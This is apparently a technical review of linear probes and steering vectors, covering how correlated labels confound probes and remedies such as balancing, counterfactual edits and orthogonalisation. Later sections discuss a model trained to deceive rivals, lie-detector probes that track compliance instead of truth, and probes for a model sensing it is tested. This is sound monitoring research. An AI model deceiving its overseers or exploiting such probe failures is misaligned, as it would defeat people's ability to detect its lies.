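A shift of 0 means the score has no net response to the nuisance, and a shift of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target would. For the score T + αN, the shift is α. The shift is positive when the score moves towards the target class that was correlated with the new nuisance value in training. Klein computes the denominator on texts in which the two labels are uncorrelated, so that the nuisance doesn't inflate it.

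Opposite changes in different texts can cancel in this average, so Klein also reports the average absolute change. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms as a control, moved the scores by a median of only 0.01 to 0.06 of the class gap.

### Equal accuracy, different mixtures

The table shows results when the labels agreed in 90% of the training examples. It includes only standard probes that were statistically equivalent to the best one, meaning the 90% confidence interval for the difference in AUROC was within 0.01 of zero.

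| Target and nuisance | Model | Best AUROC | Equivalent probes | Range of shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | Qwen | 0.966 | 9 | 0.54 to 0.83 |
| Service and food | Gemma | 0.979 | 8 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Occupation and gender | Qwen | 0.998 | 65 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| Occupation and gender | Gemma | 0.998 | 61 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Opinion and negation | Qwen | 0.992 | 45 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Opinion and negation | Gemma | 0.994 | 60 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
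| Opinion and first person | Qwen | 0.993 | 27 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| Opinion and first person | Gemma | 0.994 | 49 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

In Qwen, rewriting only what a review says about the food moved the "service" score more than halfway to the other class, even for the least sensitive of these probes. In the biographies, nearly all the probes were equally accurate, but some were more than four times as sensitive to gender as others, so comparing AUROCs would not have helped a researcher choose among them.

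AUROC does not predict sensitivity, even roughly. Among Gemma probes within 0.05 of the best AUROC, the rank correlation between AUROC and the shift was −0.61 for restaurant reviews and +0.38 for biographies. More accurate probes therefore tended to be less confounded for reviews but more confounded for biographies. These correlations are imprecise because many of the probes are variants of one another.

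Convergent evidence, which shows that a probe responds to its intended concept, also does little to reveal a mixture. When an edit changed the opinion of the service, all the most accurate restaurant probes shifted by about as much as they should (0.84 to 1.19), but many also responded to a concept they were not meant to measure.

The usual test can give a high score to a probe that measures a mixture, because the test examples have the same label correlation as the training examples. In Qwen, the best AUROC for service was 0.966 when the labels agreed 90% of the time in both training and testing, and 0.924 when they agreed half the time. A good opinion of the food helps predict a good opinion of the service at 90% agreement, but not at 50%.

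Klein's argument also applies to political attitudes, though Klein did not test them. Hu and colleagues' logistic probes are highly accurate, but that accuracy doesn't measure how far their economic score would move if a statement's social attitude changed. Those probes read only the last token, but when Klein also used only the last token in Qwen, equally accurate probes still differed widely.

### Training labels and natural associations

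The two nuisances in the product reviews help show why probes are sensitive to them. Negation naturally goes with complaints, appearing in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones. First-person words are almost unrelated to opinion, appearing in 66% of negative reviews and 68% of positive ones. If probes mainly learned natural associations, negation should have the larger effect.

Klein's probes learned an artificial association (with first-person words) at least as readily as a natural one (with negation), which points to the training labels as the main cause. When each nuisance agreed with the target in 90% of the training examples, the median shift was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person words and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. These raw numbers exaggerate the difference, because removing a negation can sharpen an opinion and push the score the other way ("bad" is stronger than "not good").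 Compared with training on uncorrelated labels, the shift was larger by 0.11 to 0.16 for first-person words and by 0.09 to 0.11 for negation.

The effect of changing the label correlation supports this. The next table gives the range of shifts in Qwen among standard probes whose AUROC is within 0.01 of the best. This group is slightly wider than the one in the previous table.

| Target and nuisance | Labels agree 50% | 70% | 90% |
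|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.02 to 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.46 to 0.89 |
| Occupation and gender | −0.04 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.14 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| Opinion and negation | −0.06 to 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Opinion and first person | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.11 to 0.25 |

Uncorrelated labels removed most of the net shift in the biographies and product reviews, but not in the restaurant reviews. Individual scores for the restaurant reviews still moved by a median of 0.25 of the class gap, although the median net shift was only 0.07. The placebo edits moved the scores by 0.06, but they changed less of the text than the human rewrites did, so part of the 0.25 may come from the size of the edits.

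Overlap in the model probably explains some of what remains. Klein predicted how strongly the difference of means would respond to food from the overlap between the service and food directions, with an average error of 0.11. The service–food pair may be a better guide to political attitudes than the gender or first-person pairs because, like economic and social attitudes, service and food are subjects on which a writer can express opinions in similar language.

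### Choosing a probe by its mixed cases

Most researchers have no carefully edited texts, but those with nuisance labels can measure AUROC on mixed cases alone, such as reviews that praise the food and criticise the service. For the score T + αN, the gap between the two target classes is 1 + α when the labels match and 1 − α in mixed cases. If the scores are noisy, a more confounded probe therefore makes more errors on mixed cases.

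The difference can be large, as in an additional experiment on online comments where the target was toxicity and the nuisance was whether a comment mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. When the two labels agreed in 90% of training examples, the most accurate probes had an AUROC below 0.5 on the mixed cases, meaning that more often than not they scored a harmless comment about these groups as more toxic than a toxic comment that mentioned neither. Klein reports this experiment separately because the judges rejected most of the edits, but the result for mixed cases does not depend on edits.

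A high score on mixed cases is not proof of a pure probe. A probe that ignored the target and reported the opposite of the nuisance would rank these cases perfectly. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a classifier's accuracy on mixed cases, A, with the accuracy A* of a clean classifier, trained on examples in which the nuisance never varies:

spuriousness = |1 − A/A*|

If a classifier had 60% accuracy and the clean one had 80%, its spuriousness would be 0.25. A classifier more accurate than the clean one would also have a positive spuriousness. On artificial texts that Kumar and colleagues could edit exactly, this measure had a correlation of 0.83 with the classifier's response to edits, so it can reasonably replace them when they are not available.

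Klein also tested whether mixed cases help in choosing a probe. The table gives the shift on test data at 90% agreement. The first two result columns cover standard probes only, and the last also allows nuisance-erased probes.

| Target and nuisance | Model | Highest AUROC | Best on mixed cases | Best on mixed cases, with erased probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | Qwen | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
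| Service and food | Gemma | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Occupation and gender | Qwen | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Occupation and gender | Gemma | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Opinion and negation | Qwen | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Opinion and negation | Gemma | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Opinion and first person | Qwen | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Opinion and first person | Gemma | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Choosing the probe by mixed cases lowered the shift wherever it had been substantial. The average loss of AUROC was at most 0.012 with standard probes and 0.007 when erased probes were also available. These losses are small, but the method only picks the best of the available probes. If every standard probe is badly confounded, as in the restaurant reviews, the chosen one will be too.

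When erased probes were available, this rule always selected one. Erased probes also did well when compared directly with ordinary logistic probes, with the layer and penalty for each type chosen by AUROC. In Qwen's biographies, the shift was 0.22 for the logistic probe and 0.07 for the erased one, with equivalent AUROC. In its restaurant reviews, the shifts were 0.83 and 0.34, though the AUROCs may have differed by slightly more than 0.01.

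Balancing the training examples helped even more. When the labels agreed in only half of them, the ordinary logistic probe's shift in Qwen's restaurant reviews fell from 0.83 to 0.13. Adding erasure reduced it to 0.02. This may be because at 90% agreement only about 200 of the 2,000 training texts are mixed cases, which makes the nuisance direction harder to estimate.

Whitening the activations before training, so that every direction has the same variance, may also help. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) shows that maximum-margin classifiers tend to favour features along the directions in which activations vary most. Whitening made probes more robust on several benchmarks, and it doesn't require nuisance labels.

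### Vectors trained without the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how accurate a probe can be when its training data contain no examples of the concept. They used 148 kinds of object in ResNet50, an image classifier. For "horse", they first trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then collected images without horses that the probe had wrongly labelled as horses, and trained a second probe to recognise those. On real test images, the second kind of probe had an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. The two probes' vectors for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

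Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on correlated features, such as grass around horses. However, their method itself accounts for some of the similarity between the two probes, because they use the first probe to choose the second's training examples. The first probe might also misclassify a cow as a horse because the animals have similar bodies, not because both stand on grass. The 74% therefore shows that accuracy is weak evidence about what a probe detects, but it doesn't show how much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from the background.

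Replacing the backgrounds of the test images with random ones is a more direct test. Ordinary probes fell from 0.83 to 0.55 accuracy, close to guessing, and the difference of means fell from 0.80 to 0.54. Some of the drop may be because the new images look unnatural. Probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 0.63 to 0.59, but they were much less accurate to begin with.

More training data improved the classification probes but hardly changed the difference of means. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues explain that a few counterexamples have little influence on an average. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, the one on a beach barely moves the mean, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit that horse.

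### Nuisances that nobody named

Klein's tests cover one named nuisance variable at a time, so a service probe that ignores food might still respond to the length of a review or the writer's tone. The experiments cover only linear probes in two models of moderate size. They show what a probe's score responds to in the text, but not whether the model uses that information.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, propose a correction that does not require naming every nuisance variable. They discuss measures based on text embeddings, such as using the distance between two papers to measure novelty. That distance can be large because the papers cover different topics. They have a language model rewrite a text without the target concept, then subtract the rewritten text's score from the original's. For a linear score, this cancels anything the two versions share. The method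 depends on the rewrite leaving everything else unchanged, which is also the weak point of Klein's edits.

Sometimes the unnamed nuisance variable is the researcher's own wording, an example of what Campbell and Fiske call *method variance*. In one of their examples, the method of measurement affected correlations more than the trait did. Classmates' ratings of children's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

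*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found something similar in probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers learn such a direction by contrasting prompts that announce a test with prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each and used all 36 pairings around identical task texts. Directions from the same pair of wordings had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 across different tasks, but directions from different pairs averaged only 0.37.

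Whether larger models appeared more or less aware of being tested depended on the wording. Across four Qwen models, the correlation between size and score ranged from −0.82 to +0.94 when Noël changed only the wording for ordinary use. With a single pair of wordings, an unlimited number of test items would raise the reliability of comparisons between the models to only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while an unlimited number of wordings would raise it to 0.54.

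## Can better-chosen examples separate the concepts?

When the two labels agreed in only half of the training texts, Klein's probes for biographies and product reviews showed almost no net response to the nuisance. For political attitudes, the equivalent is a set of statements in which economic and social stance vary independently. Two yes/no labels give four combinations, or cells, and the simplest way to make r zero is to put equally many statements in each. All four cells should also cover the same topics. For childcare, they could contain these statements:

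| | Socially left | Socially right |
|---|---|---|
| Economically left | Taxes should pay for childcare, and nurseries should teach that two mothers make a family. | Taxes should pay for childcare, and nurseries should teach that marriage needs a man and a woman. |
| Economically right | Parents should pay for childcare themselves, and nurseries should teach that two mothers make a family. | Parents should pay for childcare themselves, and nurseries should teach that marriage needs a man and a woman. |

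Let m(LR) be the average activation of the economically left, socially right statements, and likewise for the other cells. The difference-of-means directions are then

economic: ½(m(LL) − m(RL)) + ½(m(LR) − m(RR))

social: ½(m(LL) − m(LR)) + ½(m(RL) − m(RR))

Each pair of parentheses compares statements that express the same attitude on the other issue, so in the toy model the results are exactly u and v. If u and v overlap in the language model itself, the results will overlap too.

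It also helps to compare the two halves of the economic direction, one from socially left statements and the other from socially right ones. If each half is stable but their cosine similarity is low, the model has no single economic direction that works for both groups, and averaging them would hide this.

### Subsampling and reweighting

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 statements, each labeled left or right on economic and on social attitudes. The two labels agree for 90% of the statements, with 450 left on both, 450 right on both, and 50 in each of the two mixed groups. One way to remove this correlation is *subsampling*, which *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) defines as randomly reducing every group to the size of the smallest. Here that leaves 50 statements per group, or 200 in total.

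*Reweighting* keeps all 1,000 statements but makes each cell count equally. Each cell should have a total weight of 250, so a statement in a large cell gets a weight of 250/450, or about 0.56, and a mixed one gets 250/50, or 5. Because a few statements now count for a lot, the average is noisier than one from 1,000 equally weighted statements. The usual formula for the effective sample size gives

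(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360

The next table shows the results of applying both methods to the difference of means in the toy model, with 4,096 dimensions and σ² = 0.01. The last column shows how far the score moves when only the social attitude changes, as a fraction of the economic effect.

| Method | Effective sample | Cosine with the true economic direction | Response to social attitude |
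|---|---|---|---|
| All statements, equal weights | 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Subsampling | 200 | 0.74 | about 0 |
| Reweighting | 360 | 0.83 | about 0 |

Subsampling gives a vector no closer to the true direction than using all the examples does. But with equal weights, most of the error lies along v, whereas the error from subsampling is random noise spread over thousands of dimensions, with hardly any of it along v.

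The number of mixed statements limits what either method can achieve. Adding 10,000 left-left and right-right statements would raise the effective sample size for reweighting only from 360 to about 396. Adding 100 mixed statements would raise it to about 655, so a researcher with a limited budget should spend it on mixed statements.

Reweighting is less dependable for trained classifiers. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), reweighting and subsampling both solved a toy problem, but reweighting worked only if training stopped early, because the model then got worse on its weakest group. This is probably because training without a regularization penalty approaches the same maximum-margin classifier however the examples are weighted, provided the classes are separable. The earlier results reviewed in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) are mixed. Upweighting small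 groups failed in models with very many parameters, where subsampling worked, but a later comparison found the two methods competitive on common benchmarks.

### Balanced labels with unbalanced sources

Suppose the researcher fills the two mixed cells from new sources. The left-right statements come from a Catholic trade union's newsletter, the right-left ones from a libertarian blog, and the rest from politicians' speeches. Write A, B and P for the average effect of each source's style on the activations. The style part of the economic direction is then

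½(P − B) + ½(A − P) = ½(A − B)

The economic vector partly separates newsletters from blogs, even though the labels are perfectly balanced. The social vector contains the same difference with the opposite sign, which makes the cosine between the two vectors negative even if u and v are perpendicular.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that a difference of means can absorb topic, writing style or length in this way, and that hidden imbalances can survive explicit balancing. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that balancing often fails to remove only the unwanted dependence. They recommend working out what causes what in the data before balancing it. For political statements, that means checking where each cell's texts come from and drawing all four cells from the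 same sources where possible.

Learning a separate vector for each topic area, as Hu and colleagues did with their four political dimensions, controls which issue a statement is about but not which other attitudes it expresses, so it does not balance the examples either. A left-wing statement about bank regulation may mention discrimination in lending, while its right-wing counterpart appeals to thrift and family responsibility. If most pairs differ like this, the "economic" vector includes a social difference, even though every statement is about banking. Separate topic areas would be enough if the economic statements had no social content, or if that content did not vary with the economic label. Otherwise, the researcher has to balance the combinations of economic and social attitudes within each topic.

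### Pairs that change one thing

A researcher can also write two versions of each statement that differ only in economic stance, so that social attitude, topic and style cancel when one activation is subtracted from the other. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs like these to study when models decline to answer, because earlier work had taken its contrasting prompts from separate datasets, which also differed in other ways. The two prompts in each pair share a template and differ in one slot. Removing a qualifier or swapping in a name with several meanings is enough to make a question ambiguous, but making a request harmful means changing the requested action, which also changes the content. Political edits are more like the harmful requests, because reversing a view on taxes changes what the sentence proposes.

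When pairs are well matched, very few are needed to find a direction. When Noël held the task text fixed and changed only the framing, the direction from a single item had a cosine of 0.99 with the direction from the full set. With another researcher's examples, which varied in surface form, the cosine was 0.14. But the direction from matched pairs reflects everything that differs between the two versions, including the wording of the framing.

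An edit fails if it changes more than the intended concept. If a share q of the edits from economically right to left also move the statement from socially right to left, the average difference is u + qv. With q = 0.2, the social attitude enters the vector at a fifth of the strength of the economic one, and adding more pairs does not reduce that share. Errors cancel out if they are equally common in both directions, but edits tend to fail systematically. When a language model added negations to Klein's product reviews, two other models rated about a quarter of the accepted edits as wrong, mostly because a weaker phrase had replaced a strong one, as when "one-of-a-kind" became "not ordinary". In the online comments, swapping the group often changed the claim itself. For example, changing "gay" to "straight" in a sentence about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple changes what the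 baker is accused of.

Sometimes the second change is in the model's answer. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes vectors that contrast a model's successes and failures at judging whether one sentence contradicts another. On the contradiction items, the model almost always succeeded by answering "contradiction" and failed by answering "entailment", so the vector mainly captured a preference for one answer. The paper lists two possible remedies, balancing the successes and failures by class and swapping the labels in the template.

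*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses one model to edit the text and a second to judge the result. The editing model must change only what the edit requires, leaving even awkward phrasing alone, and it may declare an edit impossible. Automatic checks compare the length and look for leftover clues. In the paper's mathematics problems, the misleading opinion is a separate sentence, so the edits are exact. The childcare statements above also allow exact edits, because a researcher can replace either half without touching the other. The order of the halves should vary, especially if the researcher reads only the last token.

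### What filling the empty cells can do

If the labels always agree, the two mixed cells are empty and the data cannot identify the two directions. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite. The truth and the prescribed answer always match in trials with allies, so trials with rivals are needed to fill the mixed cells.

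Jayabahu tested this on a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned through rewards to always deceive rivals. On rival trials, a truth probe trained only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 at the final layer, so it ranked nearly all of them backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mixed cases. Empty cells don't always lead to a wrong direction. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-only probes scored 0.82 and 0.97.

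### Lie detectors that followed instructions instead of truth

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough test of better-chosen examples. They tested whether probes for lying still work when a model plays a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard from Harry Potter. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even if it suited the character. For each question, they collected one answer from the ordinary assistant and one from the character, for a total of 8,916 answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

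In this collection, one can tell which answers are true from the prompt alone. The researchers therefore also tested the probes with both answers placed after the character's prompt. There, the true answer is the unlikely one and goes against the instruction to play the character.

They suspected that earlier probes had learned one of three other concepts that usually accompany truth. For each concept, they built a test set in which every true answer lacks the concept and every false answer has it.

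| Confounding concept | Example | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | After many rounds of a quiz that rewards wrong answers, the user asks whether 11 is prime | Yes | No, which is now far more likely |
| Persona belief | The model plays Nora, who privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13 but need not say so | 42 | 13 |
| Compliance | The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets | 13, in round brackets | 11, in square brackets |

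Their own probe is an ordinary logistic regression, new mainly in its training set. The set contains true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, in three equally weighted formats: plain statements, negated statements and *forced-opposite questions*. In a forced-opposite question, the model might be told always to answer "No" and then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The true answer, "Yes", would disobey the instruction. The models gave the false answer more than 99% of the probability shared between the two, so these questions separate truth from likelihood as well as from compliance.

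The table shows AUROC in Llama 3.3 70B. The first column describes each probe's training data, and the first row is the new probe.

| Training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts plus forced-opposite questions | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Facts without chat formatting | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
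| Facts in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful (principal component) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Characters with a reason to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
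| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

All but one of the earlier probes were below chance on compliance, and the exception ranked answers backwards in two other columns.

Because the confounder tests contain only mixed cases, a probe that detected disobedience rather than truth would also score 1.00 on compliance. In another experiment, the researchers placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, so that truth went together with compliance and likelihood. The new probe still scored 0.98, so it is unlikely to be detecting disobedience. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.99 after the assistant prompt but 0.33 after the character's prompt, as expected if it measures how well an answer fits its prompt.

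Changing which token the probe reads also improved the results. The probe trained on facts without chat formatting scored 0.61 with the character's prompt. Reading the token that ends the model's turn, instead of the last word of the statement, raised that score to 0.90. Forced-opposite questions then raised it from 0.89 to 0.98, and had their clearest effect on compliance, where the score rose from 0.11 to 1.00.

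The training set was probably not balanced, either. If a false reply to a request for a fact counts as disobedience, truth and compliance agree in two-thirds of the examples, so r is about 0.33. In the toy model, a regression probe needs some mixed cases when noise is low, but not equal numbers of each label combination, which can explain why this training set was enough. A difference of means from the same examples would have kept about a third of the compliance direction.

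The three confounders do not explain all the failures. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confounder tests but 0.17 with the character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounders probably remain. The reverse happened in Llama, where the probe trained on true and false replies failed the compliance test almost completely but scored 0.90 with the character's prompt. In Gemma 3, that probe scored 0.93 with the character's prompt, higher than the new probe's 0.90.

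Fictional characters were the hardest for the new probe in every model. Its score for the Harry Potter wizard in Gemma 3 was 0.69 with the character's prompt. The researchers suggest this is because the training text describes fictional worlds so extensively that the model's facts about them are entangled with facts about the real world. They tested only single questions, in models of up to 70 billion parameters.

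### Finding or writing mixed cases

Mixed views are common among the general public. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) reports a median within-country correlation of 0.01 between social liberalism and economic left–right position across 96 countries. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found correlations of 0.21 to 0.36 in real political conversations with AI systems. With balanced yes/no labels, 32% to 40% of those conversations would be mixed. Chat logs may therefore be a better source of mixed examples than politicians' speeches.

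A text also has to express both an economic and a social attitude, and many don't. In the news paragraphs that *Political Ideology and Polarization of Policy Positions* (2021) labelled on separate dimensions, the economic stance was often neutral, alongside both liberal and conservative positions on other dimensions. Such paragraphs can't fill any of the four cells, but they can still help find the social direction because they hold economic attitude constant at neutral.

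Language models can write the missing statements, but they are least reliable for these combinations. When Bućan and colleagues asked seven models to combine an economic and a social position, the answers came 6 to 13 points closer to the requested corner of the two 0-to-100 scales for the usual combinations than for left-wing economics with tradition or right-wing economics with progress. The questionnaire itself may link the two scales. If every generated mixed statement drifts a fifth of the way towards the usual social attitude, the economic vector still contains 0.2v, even though the intended labels are balanced. Checks of the finished statements should therefore cover the strength of both attitudes as well as their labels.

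Generated text also has recurring patterns of its own. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) notes that contrasting prompts often differ in length, syntax, answer format and framing, so the resulting vector may encode these differences instead of the concept. A simple check is to train a classifier on word counts alone and see which words it uses. Noël did this with a standard set of test-like and ordinary prompts. The classifier separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choices" and "would" for one class and "write" and "message" for the other. In the political case, we would expect a classifier for economic attitude to use "tax" and "market", but if it used "however", that would suggest a difference in style.

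No such check is complete, because a researcher can balance only the concepts someone has thought of. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes a model that read chest X-rays less accurately for one sex than the other. Resampling the data by sex did not help. Researchers later found that chest drains and ECG wires appeared at different rates in men's and women's images, and that the model used them to predict disease. The accuracy gap disappeared when they balanced the test data for drains and wires.

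Each additional yes/no label doubles the number of cells to fill, so five labels (economic attitude, social attitude, formality, length and populist tone) already need 32. A researcher writing new statements can avoid filling every cell by choosing each statement's formality, length and tone at random, independently of its political labels. The style features then have no systematic link to either attitude, though in a small set some correlation will remain by chance.

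## Does making the directions orthogonal separate the concepts?

Making two overlapping learned vectors perpendicular takes a few lines of code and no new examples, but it separates the concepts only if it produces the right perpendicular pair. Many perpendicular pairs still blend both concepts, such as u + 0.4v and v − 0.4u in the earlier example with two populations.

### Gram–Schmidt and Löwdin

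In the toy model, when the two labels agree in 90% of the statements, the differences of means are

economic: a = u + 0.8v, social: b = v + 0.8u

*Gram–Schmidt* orthogonalisation keeps one vector and subtracts from the other its projection onto the first. If the researcher keeps b, the new economic vector is

a − (a·b / b·b) b = a − (1.6 / 1.64) b ≈ 0.22 (u − 0.8v)

This vector is perpendicular to b, but its social part has only changed sign. Because b is itself a blend, subtracting it removes most of u and more v than a contained. The new vector is 39 degrees from u, the same angle as a, but on the other side. Along u − 0.8v, a statement that is left-wing only on economics scores 1, one that is left-wing on both scores 0.2, and one that is left-wing only on social issues scores −0.8. The social vector b has not changed and still contains 0.8u. If the researcher had kept a and adjusted b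 instead, the roles would be reversed, so the result depends on the order.

Löwdin orthogonalisation treats the vectors equally and finds the perpendicular set closest to the originals. For two vectors of equal length, it turns both by the same angle. The sum of a and b is 1.8(u + v) and their difference is 0.2(u − v), which are perpendicular because a and b have equal length. If we scale these two vectors to length one, their sum is a multiple of u and their difference is a multiple of v. The method therefore recovers the true directions exactly, but only because u and v are perpendicular and the example is symmetric.

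In the next table, we drop the first of these assumptions. As before, c is the cosine between u and v. "Reading" is how far the economic score moves when only the social attitude changes, as a fraction of the economic effect. "Steering" is how much of v the economic vector adds for each unit of u.

| Source of the overlap | Method | Reading | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only (r = 0.8, c = 0) | None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
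| Labels only | Gram–Schmidt | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Labels only | Löwdin | 0 | 0 |
| Model only (r = 0, c = 0.6) | None | 0.60 | 0 |
| Model only | Gram–Schmidt | 0 | −0.60 |
| Model only | Löwdin | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Both (r = 0.8, c = 0.6) | None | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Both | Gram–Schmidt | −0.80 | −0.95 |
| Both | Löwdin | 0.33 | −0.33 |

Löwdin gives the same pair of directions for any label correlation below 1, so it removes the confound completely. But it also makes the directions orthogonal when the true ones overlap in the model. When that overlap is c = 0.6, the economic score still responds to social attitude, and steering the model left on economics also pushes it right on social issues. If the true directions for service and food overlapped as much as Klein found in restaurant reviews, the service score after Löwdin would respond to food 37% to 53% as strongly as to service.

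Löwdin orthogonalization also works less well when the two concepts move activations by different amounts. Suppose u and v are perpendicular, but social attitude moves activations twice as far as economic attitude does. With r = 0.8 and both learned vectors scaled to length one, the economic score after Löwdin still responds to social attitude 65% as strongly as to economic attitude. Unequal strengths are common in practice. Ghasemi and colleagues found that vectors for different traits at the same layer differed in length, especially in early layers.

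Löwdin orthogonalization is also sensitive to noise. To recover u and v, it scales the sum a + b and the difference a − b to the same length. At r = 0.8, the difference is only a ninth as long as the sum, so this scaling magnifies any estimation error in the difference.

### Penalising overlap during training

Instead of correcting finished vectors, Erogullari and colleagues learn all the vectors together and penalise overlap. Their loss is

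loss = (error in predicting activations from labels) + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Each row of C is one concept vector, and I is the identity matrix. For vectors of length one, the entries of CCᵀ are the cosines, so each pair adds 2cos² to the penalty. A pair with a cosine of 0.9 adds 1.62, while a pair with a cosine of 0.1 adds 0.02. The weight α sets how strongly the penalty counts. At α = 0 the vectors are the same as they would be without the penalty, and at very large values they are likely to be perpendicular but unrelated to the concepts. A second weight, β, makes the penalty stricter or looser for chosen pairs.

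In the toy model, the penalty pushes the two vectors apart equally, so a strong penalty turns a and b into Löwdin's pair. The penalty method therefore relies on the same assumptions as Löwdin's method.

The main tests used two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18. The researchers trained them to recognise blond hair in the celebrity photographs in CelebA, then found vectors for 40 labelled attributes. The cosines between ordinary vectors closely followed the correlations between the labels. Attributes more common in pictures of women formed one group of similar vectors, and those more common in pictures of men formed another. The vectors for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" were also similar, while those for "moustache" and "makeup" pointed in opposite directions.

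The other dataset, FunnyBirds, consists of computer-generated birds, so Erogullari and colleagues could set the correlation themselves. They gave each type of beak one particular type of tail 70% of the time and each of the two other tails 15% of the time. If the four beaks are equally common, the label correlation between the first beak and its usual tail is about 0.53.

After 300 rounds of training, the vectors were almost perfectly perpendicular in both datasets. In most experiments, the average AUROC rose at first and then settled slightly below its starting value. The change differed between concepts. In VGG16 on CelebA, AUROC rose most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young". Erogullari and colleagues also tried values of α from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, starting from random vectors. Values between 10⁻⁴ and 1 gave perpendicular vectors and a slightly higher average AUROC than training without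 the penalty, but AUROC dropped sharply at larger values.

### Is a low cosine evidence when it is the training goal?

Training directly optimizes for near-zero cosines, so they are not evidence that the concepts are separate. The high AUROC is also weak evidence of separation, as it was for Klein's probes.

The cosine between two steering vectors can even fall with almost no change in the model's behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added random perpendicular directions to steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment. With ten random directions per vector, the steering effect changed by an average of 0.06 to 0.16 standard deviations. If two vectors have a cosine of 0.8 and a different random perpendicular vector of the same length is added to each, their cosine falls to about 0.4, although each still steers the model in nearly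 the same way.

Some concepts should not have perpendicular directions. CelebA has labels for "goatee" and "no beard". If their vectors are perpendicular, adding a goatee leaves the "no beard" score unchanged when the score should fall. A researcher can use the weight β to relax the penalty for such pairs, but must already know which concepts really overlap.

Steering tests are more informative because the loss does not include their outcome. In the earlier example of steering an image generator towards "necktie", the ordinary vector added eyeglasses as well as moustaches, while the orthogonalised vector added a necktie with much less of either. The evidence is a set of example images, with no count of how often the unwanted features appeared.

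In the best test, Erogullari and colleagues trained VGG16 to use a shortcut and then tried to remove it. They put a timestamp on 40% of the blond training images and 0.5% of the others, so that the model would treat the timestamp as a sign of blond hair. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without one. They then removed the timestamp direction from the activations and measured accuracy on clean images and on images that all had timestamps. Removing the ordinary vector improved accuracy only slightly on the timestamped images and considerably reduced it on the clean ones. The classifier did well on both when they used the orthogonalised vector instead.

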